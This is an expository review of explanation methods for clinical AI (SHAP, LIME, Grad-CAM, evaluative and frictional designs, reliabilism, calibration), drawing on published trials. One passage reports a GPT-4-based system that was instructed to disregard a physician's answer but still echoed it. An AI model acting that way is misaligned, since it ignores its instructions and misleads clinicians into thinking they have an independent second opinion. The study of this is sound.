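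It depends on which finding the calculation adds first. If fever comes first, it adds 10 points and the infiltrate then adds 40. If the infiltrate comes first, it adds 20 and fever then adds 30. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

fever = (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points

infiltrate = (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points

Together they account for the whole 50-point rise. With n findings, the score for finding i is

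φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

Here S is any set of the other findings, including the empty set, |S| is the number of findings in it, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only those findings. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when finding i is added to S. With two findings, every share is ½, which gives the averages above.

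Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The starting value and the scores must add up to the model's prediction. A missing input must score zero. If the model changes so that a finding adds at least as much as before in every combination with other findings, its score must not fall.

The scores do not show that the two findings reinforce each other. Fever alone adds 10 points and an infiltrate alone adds 20, so if they worked independently the risk with both would be 40%. The other 20 points appear only when both are present, and the formula gives 10 of them to each finding. A model with no such interaction can produce the same scores:

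| | Neither | Fever alone | Infiltrate alone | Both | Score for fever | Score for infiltrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With interaction | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| Without interaction | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 20 | 30 |

Suppose the physician finds that the thermometer was faulty and the patient has no fever. If she subtracts fever's 20 points from 60%, she gets 40%. That is correct for the model without the interaction, but the model with the interaction would predict 30%. She can't tell from the scores which model she has, so she would have to correct the temperature and run the model again.

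Few real models can run without a value for an input such as white cell count, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. A score is therefore relative to those patients, and the same fever will generally score lower if most of them had fevers too. The usual shortcut for computing the scores also treats the inputs as independent, so it can pair this patient's systolic blood pressure with someone else's diastolic pressure and run the model on combinations that no living person could have.

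### LIME: a simple model around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME with a medical illustration. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. It produces such a list in five steps:

1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognize, such as symptoms, words or patches of an image.
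2. Make many variants of the case by removing parts at random. In an image, this means greying out patches.
3. Run the original model on every variant and record its predictions.
4. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble the original case.
5. Fit a short weighted sum to those predictions, with a limit on how many parts it may include.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves for cases close to this one and may be quite wrong for other patients.

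LIME can score the two-finding pneumonia model differently from SHAP. Suppose it gives almost no weight to the variant with neither finding, because that variant is the least like the real patient. The best fit then gives fever 30 points and the infiltrate 40, which is how far the prediction would fall if the patient lost that finding and kept the other. These scores describe this patient accurately, but they add up to 70 points when the prediction rose by only 50, and the fitted sum predicts a risk of −10% for somebody with neither finding. A physician may therefore see "fever +20" on one screen and "fever +30" on another for the same model and the same patient. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes LIME's method return Shapley values, as SHAP does.

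Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge two limits of their method. The recognizable parts it uses may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a list of image patches can't show that. The model may also behave so irregularly, even near the case being explained, that no simple sum fits it. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the result to the user.

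### Grad-CAM: a heatmap from the last convolutional layer

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM, a common way to make heatmaps, for convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Such a network processes an image in layers, each responding to larger and more complicated patterns than the one before. The last convolutional layer is the final stage that still preserves where each pattern occurred. It consists of many maps, one for each pattern the network has learned, and each map is a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appeared in each place.

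To make a heatmap for pneumonia, Grad-CAM first computes how much the pneumonia score would change if each number in a map rose slightly. It averages these values over the map, which gives the map a single weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ weightₖ × mapₖ).

Finally, it stretches the grid over the X-ray and colours it.

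A red patch means that patterns which tend to raise the pneumonia score were present in roughly that area. The location is approximate because the grid is coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues' networks had grids of 14 × 14 cells, so on a chest film 35 cm wide each cell would be about 2.5 cm wide. The network that Zech and colleagues used ends in a 7 × 7 grid, with cells twice as wide. Because negative totals become zero, a region that counted against pneumonia looks the same as one that made no difference.

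The heatmap also doesn't show the probability the network assigns to the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals, although the network gave both a probability of nearly zero. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as a strength, since the alteration didn't disrupt the maps. But it also means a physician can't treat a well-placed heatmap as evidence that the diagnosis is probable.

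### Influence, cause and justification

An attribution supports the claim that an input moved the model's prediction, but readers can easily take it to mean that the finding causes the disease or justifies the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues discuss an example involving collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show tubes. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. An attribution would then correctly give the tube a high score. But the tube did not cause the collapse, and it supports the diagnosis only because another doctor has already made it. In an emergency department, where nobody has inserted a tube yet, the same network might miss the patients who most need one.

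Reading influence as cause leads to mistakes about treatment. In the two-finding model, a drug that lowered the patient's temperature would cut the predicted risk from 60% to 30% without affecting the bacteria in his lung. Clinicians are tempted to read explanations this way because they understandably want to know what to change. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 studies of hospital staff, found that staff commonly used the highest-scoring factors to work out what they could modify, although most of the models were not designed for that. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), a cardiologist interviewed about a SHAP chart said they would consider it when choosing drug doses.

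The scores don't justify a diagnosis either, because they divide up a prediction the same way whether it is right or wrong. If the patient with fever and an infiltrate turns out to have heart failure and an unrelated virus, the scores for pneumonia are still 20 and 30. The scores also leave out any finding the model didn't receive. Swollen ankles might be the best clue to heart failure, but a model that takes only temperature and an X-ray can't score them.

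### What advocates say for attributions

Advocates of attributions argue first that if a hospital insists on a readable model and that model is less accurate, some patients will be misdiagnosed as a result. LIME and the general form of SHAP only need to run the model on altered inputs, so the hospital can buy whichever model performs best, replace it later, and keep the same display. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, but it works on existing convolutional networks without retraining them. Rudin's reply that readable models are often just as accurate is less convincing for X-rays.

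Supporters also point out that attributions are quick to read. A bar chart with the longest bar at the top takes seconds, and a heatmap takes even less time.

Proponents' best evidence is that attributions have exposed models that relied on something irrelevant. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors, which had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted the markers that show which side of the patient is which, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between a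 positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that happens to work there too. The same problem can arise with diseases other than COVID-19. Zech and colleagues used heatmaps to show that a network trained to identify which hospital an image came from had learned to detect a metal token that radiology technicians place at the edge of the image. In their data, 34.2% of one hospital's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of another's, so a diagnostic network could use the same token to raise or lower its predictions.

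People without medical training can also spot shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After LIME highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the change could have come from being asked again, but that is unlikely to explain most of it.

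As with the asthma rule, the people who found these errors were judging a model and had time to look at many examples. DeGrave's team also needed the marker swap to confirm what the heatmaps suggested. A physician sees one heatmap for one patient, and the error in it may be less obvious than a highlighted marker. Some of the COVID-19 heatmaps highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these regions to assess COVID-19, but a physician considering heart failure might find them sensible places to look.

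Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a model and trusting a single prediction, and an explanation can affect the two differently. In one of their examples, a network labels an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME highlights the fretboard. They write that this should increase trust in the network even though its answer is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. An engineer choosing a model might agree, but a physician needs to reject the wrong answer, and an explanation that makes it look reasonable could make that harder. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 online workers to judge from heatmaps which of two networks was more reliable, and the workers tended to choose the more accurate one. But the experiment used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so it didn't test how heatmaps affect people's ability to reject wrong predictions.

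### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians mostly ask for attributions so that they can check the system's output. Van Dort and colleagues found this in nine of their 16 studies. In one, dietitians who doubted a patient's malnutrition score looked up the factors behind it, which is the kind of checking oversight requires. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, another review, lists 11 studies in which health professionals wanted to know which features a system had used and how much each one mattered. In eight of Van Dort and colleagues' studies, clinicians also asked for information they could act on. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that they may also need published evidence to judge a prediction.

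The evidence is mixed on whether SHAP charts meet these needs. Van Dort and colleagues found five studies that described using SHAP, and in four of them clinicians had trouble understanding the charts or values. One participant objected, "I am not a mathematician". By contrast, 12 of the 15 cardiovascular professionals whom Haas and colleagues interviewed ranked SHAP first, ahead of a fitted rule and a table of changes that would alter the prediction. Presentation probably explains much of the difference. Haas and colleagues' chart had only seven laboratory values, and the interviewers briefly explained how to read it. Even so, one cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was.

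The people in those interviews also wanted trends and the normal range next to each value, neither of which a SHAP score includes. They asked for trends because a steep rise in a laboratory result can matter more than its current level. Both additions would help a physician check the recommendation against what she knows about the patient.

Many clinicians liked the chart because it agreed with them. One said the top-ranked blood test was the one they would have guessed. This agreement makes the explanation plausible, but it is little evidence that the prediction is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found that attributions tend to improve clinicians' opinions of a system but have a less clear effect on their decisions.

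### What a highlighted region leaves open

The main objection to heatmaps is that they show where the network found something but not what it found. Selvaraju and colleagues concede this about their own method, Grad-CAM. They write that it can locate the cat in a photograph, but the coarse heatmap leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

In medicine, the location of an abnormality is often undisputed, but a heatmap that covers the haze in the lower lung is compatible with both pneumonia and heart failure. Researchers sometimes overlook this. *FLIFuse*, which describes a network for telling bacterial from viral pneumonia, treats the overlap between heatmaps and visible disease as showing that the model is interpretable. The overlap suggests that the network wasn't relying on markers in the corner of the image, but it doesn't show which features of the haze the network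 used. Physicians in one of Van Dort and colleagues' studies had this difficulty with a tool that scored the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They liked being able to switch the highlighting on and off, but could not tell how the solid-looking areas of lung had affected the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues address this by combining Grad-CAM with a second method that picks out fine detail. For the tiger cat, the combined image shows stripes and pointed ears, which are easy to name. But a sharper picture of haze would still leave the physician guessing whether its density, edges or shape had raised the score. The objection is weaker for tables of data, where each score belongs to a named quantity, such as the white cell count, and the physician can look up its value.

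With an X-ray, the physician has to work out for herself what the highlighted area shows, and she will probably choose a description that fits the diagnosis on the screen. If the screen displays "pneumonia", she may take a red patch on the heatmap to mean that the network detected infected lung. Grad-CAM could also produce a heatmap for heart failure from the same X-ray. That heatmap might well cover the same haze, and neither one would show her why pneumonia scored higher.

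## The case for making clinicians compare alternatives

A heatmap shown with a diagnosis of pneumonia gives the physician reasons to consider pneumonia but not alternatives such as heart failure. Rules and attribution scores usually have the same bias, because they too explain an answer the system has already given. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that software should instead show evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the physician.

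Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence waits to hear what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and never offers an answer. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, three preferred Bluster. (This doesn't show that Prudence's friends make better decisions, and the names can't have helped Bluster.)

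### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Miller's argument starts from research on how people explain something puzzling. They think of a few hypotheses, look for evidence for and against each one, and provisionally accept the one that fits best. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found that experts narrow the options by intuition and then check the remaining ones in turn. Good decision makers look for evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it.

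A recommendation interferes with this process. The physician needs to work out which disease explains the man's cough and breathlessness. Once the software shows "pneumonia" and a heatmap, she also has to work out why it produced that answer, which leaves less time for his symptoms. She may also fixate on pneumonia and look only for findings that fit it.

Under Miller's proposal she could select heart failure and see the findings for and against it, then do the same for pneumonia. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

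weight = log [ P(finding, given the diagnosis) / P(finding, given any other diagnosis) ].

Suppose 60% of pneumonia patients have a fever, compared with 20% of other breathless patients. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm gives fever a weight of +1.1 for pneumonia. If 10% of pneumonia patients have swollen ankles, compared with 40% of the others, swollen ankles have a weight of −1.4. When the findings are independent within each group, the weights can be added, and the total of −0.3 counts slightly against pneumonia. The physician sees both findings and can disagree about either. But the percentages come from a model, and if they are wrong, the weights she compares will be wrong too.

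Two experiments with lay people tested the proposal and reached different results. Le and colleagues had participants sort houses into three price bands. Showing them evidence for each option made them more accurate and less reliant on the AI than showing them a recommendation did, with a small increase in under-reliance. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had people estimate whether four individuals earned more than the median income, and paid them more for better estimates. Offering evidence for and against did not significantly improve the estimates. People had to press a button to see this evidence, and they engaged with it only superficially. Le and colleagues displayed some evidence from the start, which may account for part of the difference in results.

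When the AI gives no recommendation, clinicians have no wrong advice to reject, so the error-catching rate no longer applies. Researchers can instead count how often the display leads clinicians to correct a wrong first diagnosis and how often it leads them to abandon a right one.

### Similar past cases

Software can support comparison by showing physicians earlier cases with known diagnoses. In Cabitza, Natali and colleagues' *Never tell me the odds* (2024), an orthopaedist first decided whether an X-ray showed a fractured vertebra. The software then displayed three similar X-rays, two with the diagnosis the orthopaedist had chosen and one with the opposite diagnosis. It gave no recommendation, and the orthopaedist could keep or change the first answer. The researchers call this "frictional" AI because it deliberately makes the doctor do some of the work.

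Sixteen orthopaedists each read 18 X-rays, making 288 decisions in all. They were right 78.8% of the time before they saw the similar cases and 80.9% afterwards. They corrected 11 of their 61 errors and changed 5 of their 227 right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is promising, but the improvement was far from statistically significant (p = 0.53). Ud Din and colleagues mistakenly call it significant in their review of 51 studies of explanations in medical imaging. Cabitza and colleagues themselves estimate that detecting an effect this small would take about 6,000 decisions.

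The retrieved cases can also mislead. For one X-ray that was hard to read, the software helpfully found an earlier patient with the same fracture at the front upper corner of a vertebra. Another X-ray contained a fracture that plain films show poorly, and the closest matches were spines with no fracture. The software chooses matches by a measure of similarity, so if that measure doesn't pick up the fracture, the matches probably won't have one. A doctor could easily mistake three old X-rays for independent pieces of evidence when the same faulty measure selected all of them.

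This problem is worse when every example shows the AI's own diagnosis. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display that adds four confirmed examples of the disease the AI diagnosed. The physician is supposed to notice if her patient's X-ray doesn't resemble them. Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four kinds of support. The AI was right about two thirds of the time.

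| Support | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the overall accuracy with examples, but this figure matches only the cases where the AI was right. Across all cases, the table implies about 55% with examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone. When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference. Physicians did just as badly on those X-rays without AI, so the images were probably difficult for everyone. Each physician saw only about one wrong diagnosis in each format, which makes the right-hand column imprecise.

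The obvious remedy is to also show examples of the competing diagnosis. If the AI diagnosed pneumonia, the physician would see four X-rays of pneumonia and four of heart failure. Solomon and colleagues did not test this.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is the smallest change to a case that would alter the model's diagnosis. Like an attribution, it describes the model's behavior, not the disease. For the man in the emergency department, it might be "with a temperature of 37.4 °C instead of 38.1 °C, the diagnosis would be heart failure". This shows the physician that the diagnosis depends on a small difference in one reading, and she can take his temperature again. For an X-ray, a second network redraws the image until the diagnosis changes. If the model had relied on the label in the corner, a faithful counterfactual would change the label but not the lungs.

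Ud Din and colleagues regard a 2022 experiment by Mertes and colleagues as the most rigorous in their review. Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images, LIME explanations or heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation. This last method traces a prediction back through the network one layer at a time. The counterfactual group reported better understanding, greater satisfaction and more trust. But the participants were not medical experts, although Ud Din and colleagues count them among the 861 clinicians in their review. More trust is an improvement only when the model is reliable, and these ratings don't show whether counterfactuals helped anyone reject a wrong diagnosis.

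### Named clinical concepts

Unlike heatmaps, concept-based explanations name what the model found, in terms clinicians already use. In one design, called a concept bottleneck, the model first predicts clinical features and then derives the diagnosis from them. A dermatologist who sees "melanoma: irregular pigment network" can look at the mole and decide whether its pigment network is irregular, although she still can't see how the model recognized that feature.

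The largest trial of such explanations in the review, by Bashir and colleagues, was on ultrasound scans of fetal growth. The software showed which anatomical landmarks it had found and whether the image was good enough to use. Ud Din and colleagues report that the 46 participating clinicians, at six hospitals, judged the explanations useful in 72.4% or 75% of cases, depending on the type of explanation. A sonographer who sees that a landmark is missing can presumably repeat the scan while the patient is still there. But the ratings don't show how often the explanations helped clinicians notice errors.

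Melanoma studies come closer to measuring that. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) presents a system that explains its diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms and marks the relevant regions of the image. Its explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with an AI that gave none. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller et al., 2025) reports a second experiment, which tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. The explanations raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) by 2.8 percentage points compared with seeing the AI's diagnosis alone. This is better evidence than a trust rating, but an average gain doesn't show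 that the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice.

These melanoma explanations still justify only one diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that uses concepts as Miller proposes, listing visual features for and against each of several skin cancer diagnoses.

Familiar terms may also make a wrong answer more convincing. Ud Din and colleagues review a study of six clinicians in which concept scores and typical examples raised confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

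### Paired arguments

Software can also present evidence for two diagnoses at once. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested what they call Judicial AI, in which the clinician acts as the judge. Clinicians first read a spinal X-ray without the software's help. They then saw two heatmaps, one showing evidence for a fracture and the other evidence against it, and could revise their answer.

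The original paper reports 16 participants, who read 18 X-rays. Fregosi, in *How to Explain in XAI?*, specifies eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists, though Ud Din and colleagues put the total at 10. Experienced clinicians became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), but less experienced clinicians did not benefit significantly. The experiment with similar cases had shown the same tendency, as six of the ten specialists improved and none of the six residents did. If this pattern is real, it is a problem, because the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow wrong advice.

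According to the review, only two of six explicit safety tests had positive results, the frictional and judicial studies. But both compared clinicians' answers before and after support, and neither had a group that received ordinary AI advice, so they can't show that comparing alternatives reduces automation bias. Some of the improvement could come from looking at the X-ray twice.

A further difficulty with paired arguments is that the justifications are, as Fregosi writes, "not necessarily factual", because their purpose is to argue persuasively for each side. Presenting two persuasive arguments may prevent either from dominating, which would be valuable if DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) is right that explanations can make a single recommendation too persuasive. But it can also make a diagnosis with a 95% probability seem no more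 likely than the alternative. In a hospital with a very accurate system, this would hide the system's most useful output from the clinicians who need it.

Fregosi plans a study in which at least 50 clinicians and medical students will each judge five cases with a single recommendation, which will be right 80% of the time, and five with opposing arguments. Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses and the opposing arguments to give participants a stronger sense that the decision is their own.

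### Who should answer first

A clinician can also compare the AI's diagnosis with her own if she makes hers before seeing the AI's. Miller cites experiments with lay people in which measures such as requiring participants to answer first slightly reduced over-reliance. Overall performance did not improve significantly, and participants liked these measures least. In the Milan mammography study described earlier, giving their own answer first barely changed how often radiologists moved towards a wrong recommendation.

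*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of whether physicians should see an AI's analysis before or after making their own diagnosis. Seventy physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, and then saw it. The system could also combine the physician's and the AI's diagnoses in a table, with the evidence for and against each one.

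Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85%, and those who answered first finished with 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points and could easily have missed a gap of three. The AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to the patient.

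Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored with ordinary references. That baseline is the second group's score on its first answers, so part of its improvement could have come from reconsidering the case. After the group consulted the AI, its scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

These results favour letting the AI go first if the aim is a higher score. The AI scored between 87% and 90% on its own, so physicians could gain a lot by following it. But the order that gives the highest average score may not be the one in which physicians catch the most AI errors, and Everett and colleagues don't report separately how physicians did when the AI was wrong.

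Having the physician answer first also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answer, but it still seems to have been influenced by it. A physician who enters "heart failure" and sees heart failure on the AI's list may think she has an independent second opinion when the list partly reflects her own answer. Software could avoid this by completing its analysis before it receives hers and hiding the result until she has answered.

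In one exchange in the trial, a physician did the kind of checking that all these designs are meant to encourage. The AI's analysis stated that the patient had a fever, and the physician objected that the case description didn't mention one. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold for fever, and the AI withdrew the claim. This physician was in the group that saw the AI's analysis first.

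### Time and effort

Comparing alternatives takes work. Physicians in the Everett trial spent more than ten minutes on each case. Those who answered first took about a minute longer on average, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Ten minutes may be reasonable for a puzzling patient on a ward, but few emergency physicians could spend that long on every chest X-ray. Miller recommends the approach only for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when there is time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that decision makers may prefer a recommendation because it is easier.

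Giving clinicians more to explore also doesn't guarantee that they will become more critical. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026), health professionals used two displays, one of which let them explore the AI's prediction interactively. Average performance did not differ detectably between the displays. But with the interactive one, less experienced clinicians were less sceptical when scepticism was appropriate, and confidence rose without a matching rise in accuracy. The overall accuracy figures didn't show this problem because most of the AI's predictions were correct.

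## The case for testing the system instead of explaining it

Rules, attributions and comparisons all leave the physician to judge a single recommendation in the few minutes she has. Supporters of testing would give most of that work to the hospital, which would test the system on many patients before anyone relied on it, keep testing it afterwards, and tell the physician how much to trust it. They think explaining the individual case adds little and may mislead her.

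Many ethicists support this view. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviewed 44 philosophical papers and found 27 against a general requirement to explain and 17 in favour. Ten of the 27 argued that the need for explanations depends on the situation.

### Treatments nobody could explain

Freyer and colleagues trace one of the main arguments to the philosopher Alex John London, who made it in 2019. His first premise is that doctors already rely on things they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood.

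The second premise is that a careful test is often more reliable than the theory behind a treatment when doctors understand causes poorly. Surgeons once performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials showed it was wrong.

The third premise is that a less accurate system can harm patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes London's warning that choosing a less accurate test can cause avoidable illness and death. London concludes that hospitals should limit each system to tasks on which testing has shown that it works, and should not insist on an explanation.

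Critics reply that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows why she chose it for this patient. She might decide against it if the trials had included few people of the patient's age. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can also compare the patient with the people an opaque AI was trained and tested on, provided the developers publish who they were.

A stronger objection is that a drug's effects carry over to new hospitals better than an AI's accuracy does. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who describes a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it then could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. But these are reasons to test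 in more places and more often, which London also recommends.

The asthma rule is a harder problem for London. London answers that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. This is true, but testing the model against hospital records would not have revealed the mistake, because the rule held in those records. A trial that sent patients with asthma home could have revealed it, but only by putting them in danger, whereas the researchers found the problem safely by reading the rule.

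### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanations can't provide the trust people want from them. Suppose an opaque program classifies skin cancers, and a second program explains its answers with heatmaps. To justify believing that the heatmaps show how the classifier works, a physician would have to know how the second program works, but it is opaque too. A third program to explain the second would leave her with the same problem.

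They propose a different basis for trust, which they call computational reliabilism. A physician is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't need to follow the process, just as she can use an MRI scanner without fully understanding it. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

- checks of its results against known solutions and real data;
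- tests of whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how somebody built it;
- its record of successes and failures in use;
- the judgement of experts.

A system's reliability justifies believing its result but not acting on it. If a reliable system predicts a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one physician may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. Both are putting safety first, and they can't tell from the prediction which of them is right.

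The argument about the second program has two weaknesses. It doesn't apply to the readable models Rudin recommends, which need no second program. Reliabilism also seems to allow trustworthy explanations. If researchers tested a heatmap method and found that it usually identified what the classifier had used, a physician could trust the heatmap for the same reason she trusts the classifier.

Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they would count transparency as further evidence of reliability. They even call it "necessary, although not sufficient". Véliz and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that trust doesn't require transparency. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma describe reliabilism as a genuine alternative to transparency and add that other evidence, such as estimates of uncertainty, could join their list. They also expect physicians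 to be able to judge the quality of the input data and whether an output is reasonable.

### The "false hope"

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called the explanation of single predictions a "false hope". Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarizes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues. The opaque model still makes the decision, usually because it is the most accurate one available, and a post-hoc explanation reveals little about its logic. But people who read the explanation think they understand the model better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". If so, an explanation could make a physician more confident without making her better at spotting errors.

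Even an accurate explanation doesn't show that a system deserves trust. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies reliabilism to forensic evidence, discusses a classifier that labelled photographs of faces "criminal" or "not criminal". An expert could explain its answers by pointing to the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose. No scientific theory connects these features to crime, so the explanation gives no reason to believe the label. It does give people an excellent reason to reject the classifier, which a high test score would not have done.

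The argument is strongest against post-hoc explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that these explanations are flawed but, according to Freyer and colleagues, conclude that hospitals should use only models that are explainable by design. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), they respond to the charge that preferring such models at the expense of accuracy is a "lethal prejudice".

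Blackman and Veerapen argue that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can be no more accurate than the best model overall. This is correct, but the two may be equally accurate, and Rudin argues that they often are. Blackman and Veerapen's argument also compares only models working alone. A physician might make more correct diagnoses with a slightly less accurate model if she could tell when it was wrong.

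### What the physician would get instead

Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes that hospitals demand promises about a system's performance instead of explanations. The developer promises that the system gives accurate probabilities, works for each group of patients it is meant for, and signals uncertainty when a case is unfamiliar. The hospital checks each promise at least once a year. If the results have become materially worse, it investigates and may suspend the system or have it retrained.

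**Prospective testing**, which means running the system on new patients as they arrive, can reveal problems that tests on past data miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, Google's system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the system's threshold for flagging a mammogram needed resetting. A physician at one of these sites would benefit from the corrected threshold, even though she might never hear about it. To find out whether the system helps her, researchers need a trial that includes clinicians. The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest model, for example, did well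 on recordings but did not significantly help dispatchers on live calls.

The physician can use subgroup results to check whether the system works for patients like hers. For the man with the cough, she could look up its accuracy in men over 65. The mammography study found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but Kelly warns that narrower groups may contain too few patients to measure accuracy.

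**Drift monitoring** checks whether the system's performance declines over time. On most days, the physician sees no output from it. When it detects a problem, she may receive a warning, or the hospital may switch the system off.

**Calibrated probabilities** match what actually happens. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients to whom it gives an 80% probability of pneumonia will have pneumonia. To measure calibration, researchers group patients by predicted probability, find the gap between prediction and outcome in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

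calibration error = Σ (patients in group / all patients) × |predicted rate − actual rate|.

Suppose the system gives 100 patients a 90% probability of pneumonia, and 80 of them have it. It gives another 300 a probability of 60%, and 180 have it. The gaps between the predicted and actual rates are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error, averaged over all 400 patients, is 2.5 points. When the screen shows "pneumonia, 62%", the physician has good reason to keep considering heart failure.

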